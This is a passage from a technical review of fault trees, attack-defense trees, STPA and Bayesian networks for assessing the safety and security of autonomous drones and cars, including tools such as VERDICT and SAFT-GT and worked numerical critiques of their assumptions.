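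Pavlitska and colleagues assessed each limitation with two standard procedures from the car industry. In the hazard analysis, they rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. In the threat analysis, they rated the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. Poor generalization and sensitivity to small changes were high risks in the threat analysis. Implausible outputs matter more for security than for safety, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose. They set the ratings by their own judgement and considered only cameras.

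A joint tree would connect the two tables. Poor generalization appears in the hazard table as a detector that fails in unfamiliar conditions, and in the threat table as an attacker who puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car. In a tree, this weakness would be one leaf with two parents, so the tree would show that better training data reduces both risks. It would also show that the rating for how often a situation arises only makes sense if nobody arranges the situation. Some entries would not fit in the tree, such as the lack of an explanation for a decision, which can't be a leaf because it isn't an event.

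The tree would add most by showing how the camera's error affects the rest of the car. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as a high risk, and list sensor fusion among the possible remedies. Suppose the sticker fools the camera 90% of the time and the lidar still misses one obstacle in 100. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake for the vehicle with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. If both sensors must agree, the probability is about 0.9, so fusion provides almost no protection.

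## Generating trees from models of the system

The tree for a missed obstacle has 11 leaves, so an analyst can draw it on one page. A real vehicle or drone runs dozens of programs, each with its own libraries, and a tree that covers them all can have over a thousand nodes. Drawing that tree by hand would take a long time, and it would soon be out of date, because engineers change the design and researchers keep finding new software vulnerabilities. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) counts 25,068 vulnerabilities published in 2022, about 69 a day, and the pace has risen since.

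An alternative is to describe the system and have a program derive the tree. The description, called an architecture model, lists the components and their connections. It also needs a rule for how errors spread from each component's inputs to its outputs. It can include facts that matter to an attacker, such as which version of a library a component uses.

*VERDICT* (Meng, Larraz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the mechanism that drops a delivery drone's package. The mechanism stops reporting its status if it breaks down (probability 10^−8^) or receives no commands. The program turns this rule into an OR gate with a leaf for the breakdown, then follows the connection back to the component that sends the commands. It adds another gate for that component's rule, and continues until no inputs remain. If an engineer later changes a connection, the program can rebuild the tree.

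Somebody still has to write the rules, and Meng and colleagues compared two ways of doing so for a system with three sensors and a component that takes a vote among them. Describing the architecture alone took 31 lines of code. Their own notation added 54 lines, and an existing standard for describing errors added 98.

### VERDICT

VERDICT is a tool from GE Research, developed with funding from the US defense research agency DARPA. It reads models written in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for embedded systems, and generates both fault trees and attack-defense trees.

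VERDICT takes its attacks from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and its defenses from NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US government systems. It uses only CAPEC's most abstract patterns, because the detailed ones mostly concern office computers. For example, an attacker often can't flood an embedded system with one particular type of internet message, but can flood any incoming connection in some way. Meng and colleagues judged 37 of the 61 abstract patterns relevant to embedded systems.

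Rules determine which attack patterns apply to which components. In fuzzing, for example, an attacker sends malformed inputs to provoke errors. This pattern applies to any component that contains software, is inside the trusted part of the system, and receives untrusted data. The corresponding defense is input validation.

An attack has a likelihood of 1 unless a defense lowers it. Meng and colleagues chose this worst case because attack likelihood is difficult to estimate and the estimates soon go out of date. Each defense has a level of 0, 3, 5, 7 or 9 for how rigorously engineers implement it, and a defense at level *n* lowers the likelihood to 10^−*n*^. An OR gate over attacks takes the highest likelihood among its inputs, and an AND gate takes the lowest. The resulting likelihood must stay below a limit that depends on how bad a successful attack would be, such as 10^−5^ for "major"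 consequences and 10^−7^ for "hazardous" ones.

These likelihoods are assigned by level, not measured. The levels come from aviation standards, which require a development team to meet 57 objectives for level 5 and 65 for level 7. Meeting the eight extra objectives, with more independent checking, therefore lowers the assigned likelihood a hundredfold for every defense against every attack. Meng and colleagues write that the likelihoods are not probabilities and are meaningful only relative to one another.

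### Letting a solver choose the defenses

Meng, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Attack–defense tree-based analysis and optimal defense synthesis for system design*, explain how VERDICT finds the cheapest set of defenses that is good enough. Their toy example is a drone with a remote control, a main controller and a simple backup controller that can bring the drone home. An attacker can steal the remote, or can tamper with the main controller's software and also deceive the backup. The limit is 10^−5^, so every defense that the drone relies on must reach level 5. At that level, the relevant costs are:

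- 10 for access control on the remote, which makes a stolen remote useless;
- 20 for a defense on the backup;
- 10, 10 and 15 for three defenses on the main controller, which work only together.

(A physical lock for the remote is also available, but an attacker can get around it unless the remote has access control too.) The program translates the tree into a formula about spending. If *r* is the amount spent on the remote's access control, *k* the amount spent on the backup, and *m*~1~, *m*~2~ and *m*~3~ the amounts spent on the main controller, the spending is sufficient when

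$$r \ge 10 \;\land\; \big(k \ge 20 \;\lor\; (m_1 \ge 10 \land m_2 \ge 10 \land m_3 \ge 15)\big)$$

AND and OR are swapped because the attacker needs only one of the routes but both controllers. The defender must therefore block both routes but can protect just one controller. The general-purpose solver Z3 then finds the smallest total that satisfies the formula, which is 10 + 20 = 30.

The solver can also start from a system's existing defenses. If they are insufficient, it treats their cost as already spent and looks for the cheapest additions. If they are sufficient, it looks for defenses to remove or weaken. The table shows the results for the toy drone and a more detailed model of a delivery drone with 12 components.

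| Existing defenses | Toy drone | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Spend 30 | Spend 273 |
| Insufficient | Spend 30 on top of the 16 already spent | Spend another 14 |
| Sufficient | Reduce the cost from 61 to 45 | Save 7 |

For the delivery drone, each defense has a cost equal to its level. The recommended level is 7, so a total cost of 273 means 39 defenses, and the solver has in effect minimized the number of defenses. The additional cost of 14 is for supply chain security and tamper protection on the mechanism that drops the package. Once these are in place, the solver recommends removing physical access control from the GPS receiver, which reduces the cost by 7. The analysis took a couple of seconds.

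Because the solution is minimal, the drone would violate at least one requirement if any one of the 39 defenses didn't work. Otherwise, the solver could have left that defense out. The recommendation about the GPS receiver is therefore only as reliable as the catalogue and the model, and an engineer might reasonably keep the protection in case either is wrong.

### Two trees that never meet

VERDICT generates both kinds of tree from one model but keeps them separate. The fault trees contain accidents and their probabilities, while the attack-defense trees contain attacks, defenses and likelihoods. Meng and colleagues tell users not to compare the probabilities with the likelihoods. Only the assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets its requirements, combines the results. In it, a goal such as delivering the package turns green if all the safety and security requirements under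 it hold, and red otherwise.

As a result, VERDICT never finds a cut set that combines an accident with an attack. In the toy drone, the solver protects the backup and leaves the main controller open to tampering. But if the backup breaks down by itself, nothing stops an attacker who has tampered with the main controller. The attack has a likelihood of 1, so if each controller breaks down on one flight in 1,000, a joint tree with both numbers on one scale would give this combination a value of 0.001, a hundred times the limit.

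If the designer protected the main controller instead, it could break down while the attacker deceived the backup. The designer would have to protect both, which would cost 65 instead of 30. The design that costs 30 can pass each of two separate analyses.

### Reading the model from a running drone

SAFT-GT, the toolchain that Pekaric and colleagues built, does produce a joint tree. It also extracts most of the architecture model from a system while it runs. Their test system was a drone in a laboratory, controlled by programs that exchange messages through a common framework, the Robot Operating System. The toolchain works as follows:

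1. It asks the framework which programs are running and which messages they exchange.
2. It looks at the files that each program has open and works out which libraries, in which versions, the program depends on.
3. It searches a public database of about 272,400 known vulnerabilities for those libraries and builds a small attack tree for each match.
4. It takes a fault tree that a safety expert has drawn by hand, with marked places where an attack could cause a failure. Each mark specifies the target and the necessary effect, such as a serious loss of availability.
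5. It fills the gap between the expert's general events and the specific vulnerabilities with reusable fragments. One fragment, for example, specifies that a platform is corrupted if any of its components is.
6. It attaches every attack tree that meets the conditions, with an OR gate if there are several.

In one case, the toolchain found that a program used version 2.1.1 of a messaging library. Versions before 2.4.0 have a flaw that lets an attacker flood a target with traffic, so the toolchain attached this flaw below "messages get lost".

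The drone had 21 programs, and the toolchain found 265 dependencies and 77 vulnerabilities. Three hand-drawn fault trees with 13, 11 and 33 nodes grew to 38, 926 and 1,845 nodes. The largest has 814 gates, compared with 24 in the largest attack-fault tree in Kolb and colleagues' survey.

Some of these nodes should not be there. The toolchain found 45 of the vulnerabilities by standard product name and the other 32 by searching their descriptions, which is more likely to produce false matches. Pekaric and colleagues kept the doubtful matches to show that the toolchain can handle large models.

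| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Read the programs and messages | 5 seconds |
| Find the libraries | 274 seconds |
| Find vulnerabilities and build attack trees | 553 seconds |
| Attach them to one fault tree | 10 to 22 seconds |
| Convert and analyze the result | 3 to 4 seconds |

A complete run takes about 15 minutes. Pekaric and colleagues want the drone to use the result when it decides whether to change its own configuration, and 15 minutes is a large part of a small drone's flight. The slow steps only have to run again if the software or the vulnerability database changes, but activating a new program in flight changes the software.

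Seven researchers rated the SAFT-GT approach at a workshop. Two found it very relevant, four found it relevant, and one was neutral. Only one called it applicable and six were neutral, but they gave this rating before hearing how the trees are combined. Five were neutral about the relevance of combining the trees, the step that distinguishes SAFT-GT from an ordinary vulnerability scanner. None had used the toolchain, and as a group they knew more about safety than security.

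### Storm and the mean time to failure

The last step uses Storm, a program that checks models with random behaviour. It can turn a fault tree with exponential failure times into a Markov process and calculate the mean time to the top event directly. Pekaric and colleagues preferred Storm to UPPAAL SMC, which would need at least 100,000 simulated runs for a reliable result.

Storm needs a rate for every leaf. For vulnerabilities, SAFT-GT derives the rate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. It chooses the rate so that the probability of exploitation reaches *s* after 30 days:

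$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-s)}{30 \text{ days}}$$

A score of 0.1 gives λ ≈ 0.0035 per day, or a mean time of about 285 days. Suppose messages also get lost by accident once every 500 days on average. The two rates add under an OR gate, so the mean time to losing messages is 1/(1/285 + 1/500) ≈ 181 days. Patching the vulnerability raises this mean time to 500 days.

A longer mean time is therefore safer. At one point, Pekaric and colleagues write the reverse, that a falling value indicates a more secure state, but a drone using that rule would rank the unpatched software as more secure.

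In the printed example, a damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7 in the fault tree and a failure rate of 0.7 in the input for Storm. The formula for attacks gives rates per second. If the rotor's rate were also per second, the rotor would fail after 1.4 seconds on average, and no patch would visibly change the result. The example may only illustrate the file format, but it shows that even a relative comparison requires every leaf to use the same unit.

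### What an exploit score measures

EPSS comes from FIRST, an international forum of security teams. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the score as the probability of observing any attempt to exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days. The attempts can happen anywhere. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the data come from worldwide sensor networks, one of which has tens of thousands of devices. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the score does not account for the defenses in any particular environment.

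SAFT-GT treats this score as the probability of a successful attack on one drone, and the resulting estimate can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose 100,000 devices use a library and attackers try to exploit it on 1% of them each month. Sensors will almost certainly detect at least one attempt, so the score might be 0.95. The formula gives a mean time of 10 days. But each device has only a 1% chance of an attempt in a month, so the mean time to an attempt is about eight years, and the attempt may fail.

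The score can also understate the risk. A vulnerability in rare laboratory software may have a score near zero because nobody has exploited it, but an attacker who targets a particular laboratory could still use it. FIRST advises that evidence of actual exploitation should replace the score. SAFT-GT assigns the scores automatically, so an analyst would have to make that correction by hand.

Adding up many small scores makes the problem worse. If each of the 77 vulnerabilities had a score of 0.01 and could cause the top event on its own, the mean time would be 39 days. Without the 32 doubtful matches, it would rise to 66 days.

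The time window has also changed. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) predicted exploitation within twelve months of a vulnerability's publication. The second version of EPSS switched to the next 30 days because companies usually plan their patches about a month ahead. Pekaric and colleagues quote the old definition but use the 30-day window in their formula, which is correct for current scores. With a twelve-month window, a score of 0.1 would give a mean time of about nine and a half years instead of 285 days. They also write that the scores change once a year, but FIRST publishes new ones daily.

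*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts scores in the same way, assuming a constant rate over the year, so a 30-day score of 0.1 becomes a yearly probability of 0.72. Because the scores change daily, this figure applies only to a year in which nothing new happens to the vulnerability.

### What generated trees miss in learned components

Suppose the drone used a neural network to spot people on the ground. SAFT-GT would find the library that runs the network and list the library's known vulnerabilities. It would find nothing about the network's own weaknesses, because the database covers software products and the trained network is a file of numbers made for this drone. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the tree would stay the same because the library and its version would not change. Patching the library would raise the mean time to failure, but the network would still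 miss people in low sun.

One of the workshop's experts noted that an attacker can get into a system without network connections only through its sensors, so the analysis would have to shift to them. Another pointed out that a model of data flow does not include an attacker who flips bits in memory with magnetic fields.

VERDICT's rules for how errors spread only cover bad outputs caused by a bad input or a breakdown, so the engineer has to add an event for errors that a learned component makes without either. Shared conditions are harder to include, because the program builds the tree by following connections in the model. Glare can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, but the model has no connection that represents this. An engineer could fix this by adding the weather to the model as a component connected to both sensors.

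The same approach could cover attacks on learned components. Meng and colleagues suggest supporting customized catalogues of attacks and defenses in future work. A rule might list evasion as an attack on any trained model that receives images from a public place, and adversarial training as a defense. Yamaguchi and Aoki's table of evasion methods already contains much of the information such rules would need.

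VERDICT's likelihoods would not carry over, however. Under its scheme, adversarial training at level 7 would lower the likelihood of a successful attack to 10^−7^. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarially trained models still misclassified nearly half of the attacked images in one standard test. A rigorous development process cannot reduce that rate to one in ten million, so the leaf should use the measured rate.

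Language models could help with the parts that people still write by hand, such as the fault trees, the fragments and the rules. Pekaric and colleagues suggest using language models to search social networks and underground forums for attacks that no database lists. If a language model drafted a tree, an ordinary program could check that the tree had no loops and that every component in it existed in the architecture model. The program could not check whether each gate was right. For the two sensors that each miss one obstacle in 100, drawing an OR gate instead of the AND gate would make the calculated probability 199 times as high. A missing leaf is harder to find than a wrong gate, because a reviewer can at least see the gate in the drawing.

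## Where trees stop working

An analyst can add a missing leaf to a tree once somebody notices it is missing. But critics of fault trees argue that a tree is the wrong kind of model for learning systems and for attackers who adapt to them. Their argument has six premises, each with a separate answer.

### A fixed list of leaves

Fault tree analysis has rules for joining events but offers little guidance on finding them. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, says this is why many finished trees are later found to omit important events. For example, a real tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system covers the cases where no alert appears and where the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm, but not the case where the controller does not notice the alert.

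Even a complete list of attacks on learned components goes out of date. In the 2024 tests, most sign attacks had no effect on production cars, so an analyst might reasonably have given such attacks a low probability. The far more successful attack of 2025 may have been tested on different cars, but a tree drawn in 2024 could not have had a leaf for its method.

Regenerating the tree while the system runs, as SAFT-GT does, helps only if the new attack is in a database of software vulnerabilities, which usually doesn't include evasion methods. A better approach is to end the tree one level higher, where the analyst replaces the list of methods with the single event "an attacker makes the camera miss the obstacle" and assumes that it happens. The result then depends on the lidar and on how the fusion software combines the two sensors. The analysis holds for any new way of fooling the camera,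 but not for a new way of fooling both sensors at once. However, the tree no longer helps the analyst choose between defenses against particular attacks.

### Harm with nothing broken

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that many accidents now happen while every component works as its designers intended. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident happens when interactions between a system's parts violate a safety constraint, such as a pressure limit, even if nothing has failed.

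The main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The plant was restarting after a shutdown to replace its catalyst. Operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a vessel rose too high, a protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded, even though the protection system and the relief devices had all worked as designed.

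A tree can represent the Moerdijk accident, because its leaves don't have to be broken parts. A detector's weakness at night, for example, is already a leaf. An AND gate could join "the catalyst reacts with ethylbenzene", "the protection system closes the outlet" and "the operators keep heating". But an analyst looking for failures would probably never have drawn that gate, since everyone at the plant believed the reaction was impossible. Leveson's argument is therefore a stronger criticism of how analysts search for causes than of what a tree can express.

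System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the search method built on STAMP. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how those unsafe commands could come about, for example because a controller has a wrong picture of the system's state.

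In the third step, the analyst checks four ways a command can be unsafe. Thomas uses train doors as an example, and the table shows the four ways for the command to open them.

| Problem with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing or not followed | Passengers can't get out in an emergency |
| Given when it is unsafe | The doors open between stations |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The doors open before the train has stopped |
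| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The doors open only partway in an emergency |

At Moerdijk, one of the commands to check would have been "close the outlet", which is unsafe whenever gas is forming. An analyst can see this without knowing which reaction might produce the gas, although Leveson did the analysis after the explosion, when it was easier to see. The method also covers attacks, because it does not separate deliberate causes from accidental ones. For example, "the car does not brake for an obstacle" stays on the list of unsafe actions however an attacker fools the detector.

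Unlike a tree, STPA doesn't provide minimal cut sets or probabilities. Thomas doesn't consider the lack of probabilities a loss. He argues that a requirement is either flawed or safe, so any probability in between only shows that the engineers haven't finished their work. This is a good argument about written requirements but a poor one about a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians, because the engineers may know about the misses, be unable to remove them, and still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

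Without numbers, it is also hard to decide which findings in a long list to address first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), the analysis can yield a few thousand requirements for an autonomous vehicle or a helicopter operation, and engineers lack frameworks for ranking them. The analysis can still be useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

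### Feedback loops

When a drone corrects its course, it changes what its sensors detect next. If the correction is too small to avoid an obstacle, the drone gets closer to it and has less time to correct again. A fault tree can't represent this feedback loop because no path in the tree can return to where it started.

An analyst can unroll the loop by drawing a copy of every event for each moment, so that an error at one moment is a cause of the error at the next. This works for a few steps, but a five-second approach at ten sensor readings a second needs 50 copies of each event, and yes-or-no events are a clumsy way to record distance and speed. Bayesian networks can't contain loops either, and Kolb and colleagues note that they can represent time only in their dynamic form, which also copies events for each moment.

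Closed-loop simulation models the feedback loop directly. The real control software sends commands to a simulated vehicle, the simulator calculates how the vehicle moves, and the software receives sensor readings from the new position. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combined such a simulation with STPA for a delivery drone that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results). The drone has no separate modules for navigation and steering, so they could not draw the usual control structure. Instead, they split the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and tested obstacle avoidance in increasing wind.

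| Wind speed (m/s) | Obstacle avoided |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In the failed runs at 9 m/s, the drone's corrections were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. Nothing was broken, and no single wrong reading explains the crashes, so a fault tree drawn in advance would probably have contained little more than a leaf labeled "strong wind".

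The test results of Senczyszyn and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to use with familiar obstacles and wind up to 4.5 m/s. They ran 20 flights per test, so the 95% success rate means that one flight failed. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. In the test without wind, the drone also came closer to the obstacle than the required 0.25 metres, which their analysis lists as a hazard.

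A simulation shows that the drone crashes, but not which combinations of causes are sufficient. It also covers only the conditions programmed into it, and Senczyszyn and colleagues warn that real flights may reveal problems no simulation can capture. Alongside a tree, a simulation is best used to supply the probability for a leaf. If 8% of flights have wind of 4.5 m/s, 2% have 9 m/s and the rest have less, the leaf "the drone fails to avoid the obstacle" gets 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.013. If an attacker can choose a day with 9 m/s wind, the leaf gets 0.45. The tree can then combine this leaf with a broken lidar or a jammed radio, each of which would take thousands of extra flights to simulate.

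### Yes-or-no events and Bayesian networks

Sensors detect objects less reliably the more hidden the objects are. Gansch and colleagues analyze an invented pair of car sensors. The first misses an object of normal size 3% of the time if the object is largely hidden, 1.5% if partly hidden and 0.5% if in full view. A fault tree has one leaf for "hidden", so the analyst has to decide how hidden an object must be to make the leaf true. If only largely hidden objects count, about two thirds of the sensor's misses happen while the leaf is false.

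The leaves of a state/event fault tree can have three states, which solves this particular problem. A more general answer is a Bayesian network, a graph in which every event has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its direct causes. Any static fault tree with independent leaves can be rewritten as such a network. Each leaf becomes a node without causes. Each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. The probability of the top event is then

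$$P(\text{top}) = \sum_x f(x) \prod_i P(x_i)$$

where *x* runs over all combinations of the leaves and *f* is the structure function. For the two pumps that share a power supply, five of the eight combinations cause the loss of both pumps, and their probabilities add up to 0.109, the same figure as before. The network can also calculate backward. If both pumps have stopped, the power supply has failed with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 92%.

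A fault tree is therefore a Bayesian network with three restrictions: events have two states, leaves are independent of one another, and a gate's inputs fully determine its output. Gansch and colleagues drop all three restrictions. The table compares an AND gate with their node for the fusion software, which combines the outputs of the two sensors.

| Sensors that miss the object | AND gate | Fusion node |
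|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.95 |
| One | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A fault tree and a network for the same pair of sensors lead to different priorities. In the fault tree, hidden objects rank third of four causes by how strongly each affects the probability of a miss. They rank first in the network, because dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and also makes the other less reliable. Eliminating dense traffic makes a miss impossible in the fault tree but only reduces misses by a factor of 3.6 in the network, where the sensors also miss some objects in light traffic.

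Their network is causal, meaning its arrows run from causes to effects. This matters when somebody changes the system. In another of their invented examples, the weather affects both the brightness of a camera image and the detector's performance. The table shows the miss rates that follow from the example's probabilities.

| Brightness | Misses among images with this brightness | Misses if every image had it |
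|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Bright images have the fewest misses because most of them come from sunny days, when the detector does well anyway. An engineer who relied on the middle column would brighten the images, which would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting them toward medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

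The distinction matters just as much for attacks, which Gansch and colleagues don't discuss. An attacker who shines a lamp at the camera changes the brightness but not the weather, so the last column applies. An analyst who used the middle column might conclude that the lamp helps the detector.

A network needs far more numbers than a tree. An event with ten yes-or-no causes has a table with 1,024 rows, while an AND gate over ten inputs needs no numbers. The network also has no minimal cut sets, though an analyst can look for dangerous combinations by setting two conditions at a time. In the sensor example, a miss is 32 times as likely for a largely hidden object in dense traffic as for a fully visible object in light traffic. The example's figures all come from invented data, and Gansch and colleagues say the next step is a test with real data.

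### Retraining

To fix the drone's problems, Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it further. They added training stages at each level of wind, with three million time steps per stage, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They haven't yet published results for the retrained drone, so every number in the wind table describes the old controller. The new one may do better at 9 m/s and worse in still air, much as adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

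Retraining usually leaves the shape of the tree unchanged, since the drone still has the same sensors and can still hit an obstacle. But it makes the numbers in the tree out of date, and regenerating the tree from software versions won't update them. The Shell plant at Moerdijk had the same problem with a simpler component, a catalyst. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests, even after similar incidents at other Shell plants.

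Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and checking whether they still hold. For a learned component, each leaf could record the version of the model that engineers tested, and the leaf's number would stop being valid when they retrained the model. Retesting after each change is practical for a detector that changes once a year, but much harder for one that changes every week if showing that it meets its budget takes 15,000 approaches without a failure, as in the aircraft example. A component that keeps learning while in use has no fixed version to test, so its leaf can only have a cautious upper limit that something outside the component enforces.

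### Attackers who learn

Suppose an attacker has five sticker designs, knows that exactly one fools a certain car, and can watch the car's reaction after each attempt. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. A tree that treats five attempts as independent gives a 1 − 0.8^5^ ≈ 0.67 probability of at least one success. But the attacker won't reuse a design that has failed, so the true probability of success within five attempts is 1. Fixed weights, like those in the evasion tree for image classifiers, don't account for this kind of learning.

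Games partly answer the objection. In Aslanyan and colleagues' game, the attacker knows all the probabilities from the start and so has nothing to learn about the defenses. Fedorov works out which defenses stop the theft of a company's data, assuming that both sides have unlimited resources. The cheapest attack in Fedorov's tree costs 40. Training employees to recognise phishing costs 15 but leaves the cheapest attack at 40, because the attacker can steal credentials another way. Storing the decryption key offline costs 30 and stops every attack in the tree.

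This attacker has, in effect, finished learning, so the analyst doesn't have to model how the learning happens. Planning for such an attacker is sensible if the system will be in use for years. But the method can't show how long the learning takes, which a defender who replaces the detector every month needs to know. In the sticker example, an attacker who can make only two attempts before each replacement succeeds with probability 0.4 per month, if each new detector is again vulnerable to one unknown design. A game with hidden information could represent both sides' learning, but such games are much harder to solve, and the attacker's moves would still be a fixed list.

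### Comparisons on the same system

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students look for software safety requirements in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students used fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of how each component can fail and with what effect. Each of the three groups of seven used every method once, on a different system each time.

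| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute. The students found it about as easy to use and understand as fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but it measures only how many requirements each method produced, not how many of the real ones it found. There are also only three group reports for each method, and the STPA groups may have had to stop early because of the two-hour limit. The second column is better evidence, because a long list of similar requirements would not raise it.

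Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake. The brake is the worked example in ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment. Leveson and colleagues found hazards that the guide's process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant accepts that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods but warns against generalising from it. An example written to teach a process may not be the best analysis the process can produce.

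Leveson considers most published comparisons weak, partly because the STPA teams are often inexperienced. Leveson thinks the best is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant that compared STPA with HAZOP, a method that examines deviations from normal operation. Both teams were experts, and neither knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that had contributed to the fire. HAZOP is not a tree method, so this result is weak evidence about fault trees. None of these three comparisons involved attackers.

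Other researchers combine the methods. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analyzed a remotely supervised cargo ship in the North Sea. They used STPA to find unsafe commands and their causes, then made those causes branches of a fault tree for a collision. The main branches include poor perception, a disturbed radio link, and a conflict between the ship's software and the shore operators over who is in control. This conflict can occur without any part failing, so it is the kind of cause that Leveson expects a search for failures to miss. The tree also shows the effects of design changes, such as adding a second communication link, which removes some single points of failure.

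Voutzoulidis and Tigkas calculated no probabilities because reliable data on autonomous navigation are scarce, and they checked the model only for consistency and plausibility. *AV-SLAF* similarly combines STPA with cause trees for autonomous vehicles in a port. It produced 84 pairs, each a limitation in the vehicle's software and a condition that triggers it. An analyst could put each pair under an AND gate in a joint tree, then add the attack steps that would create the same condition on purpose.
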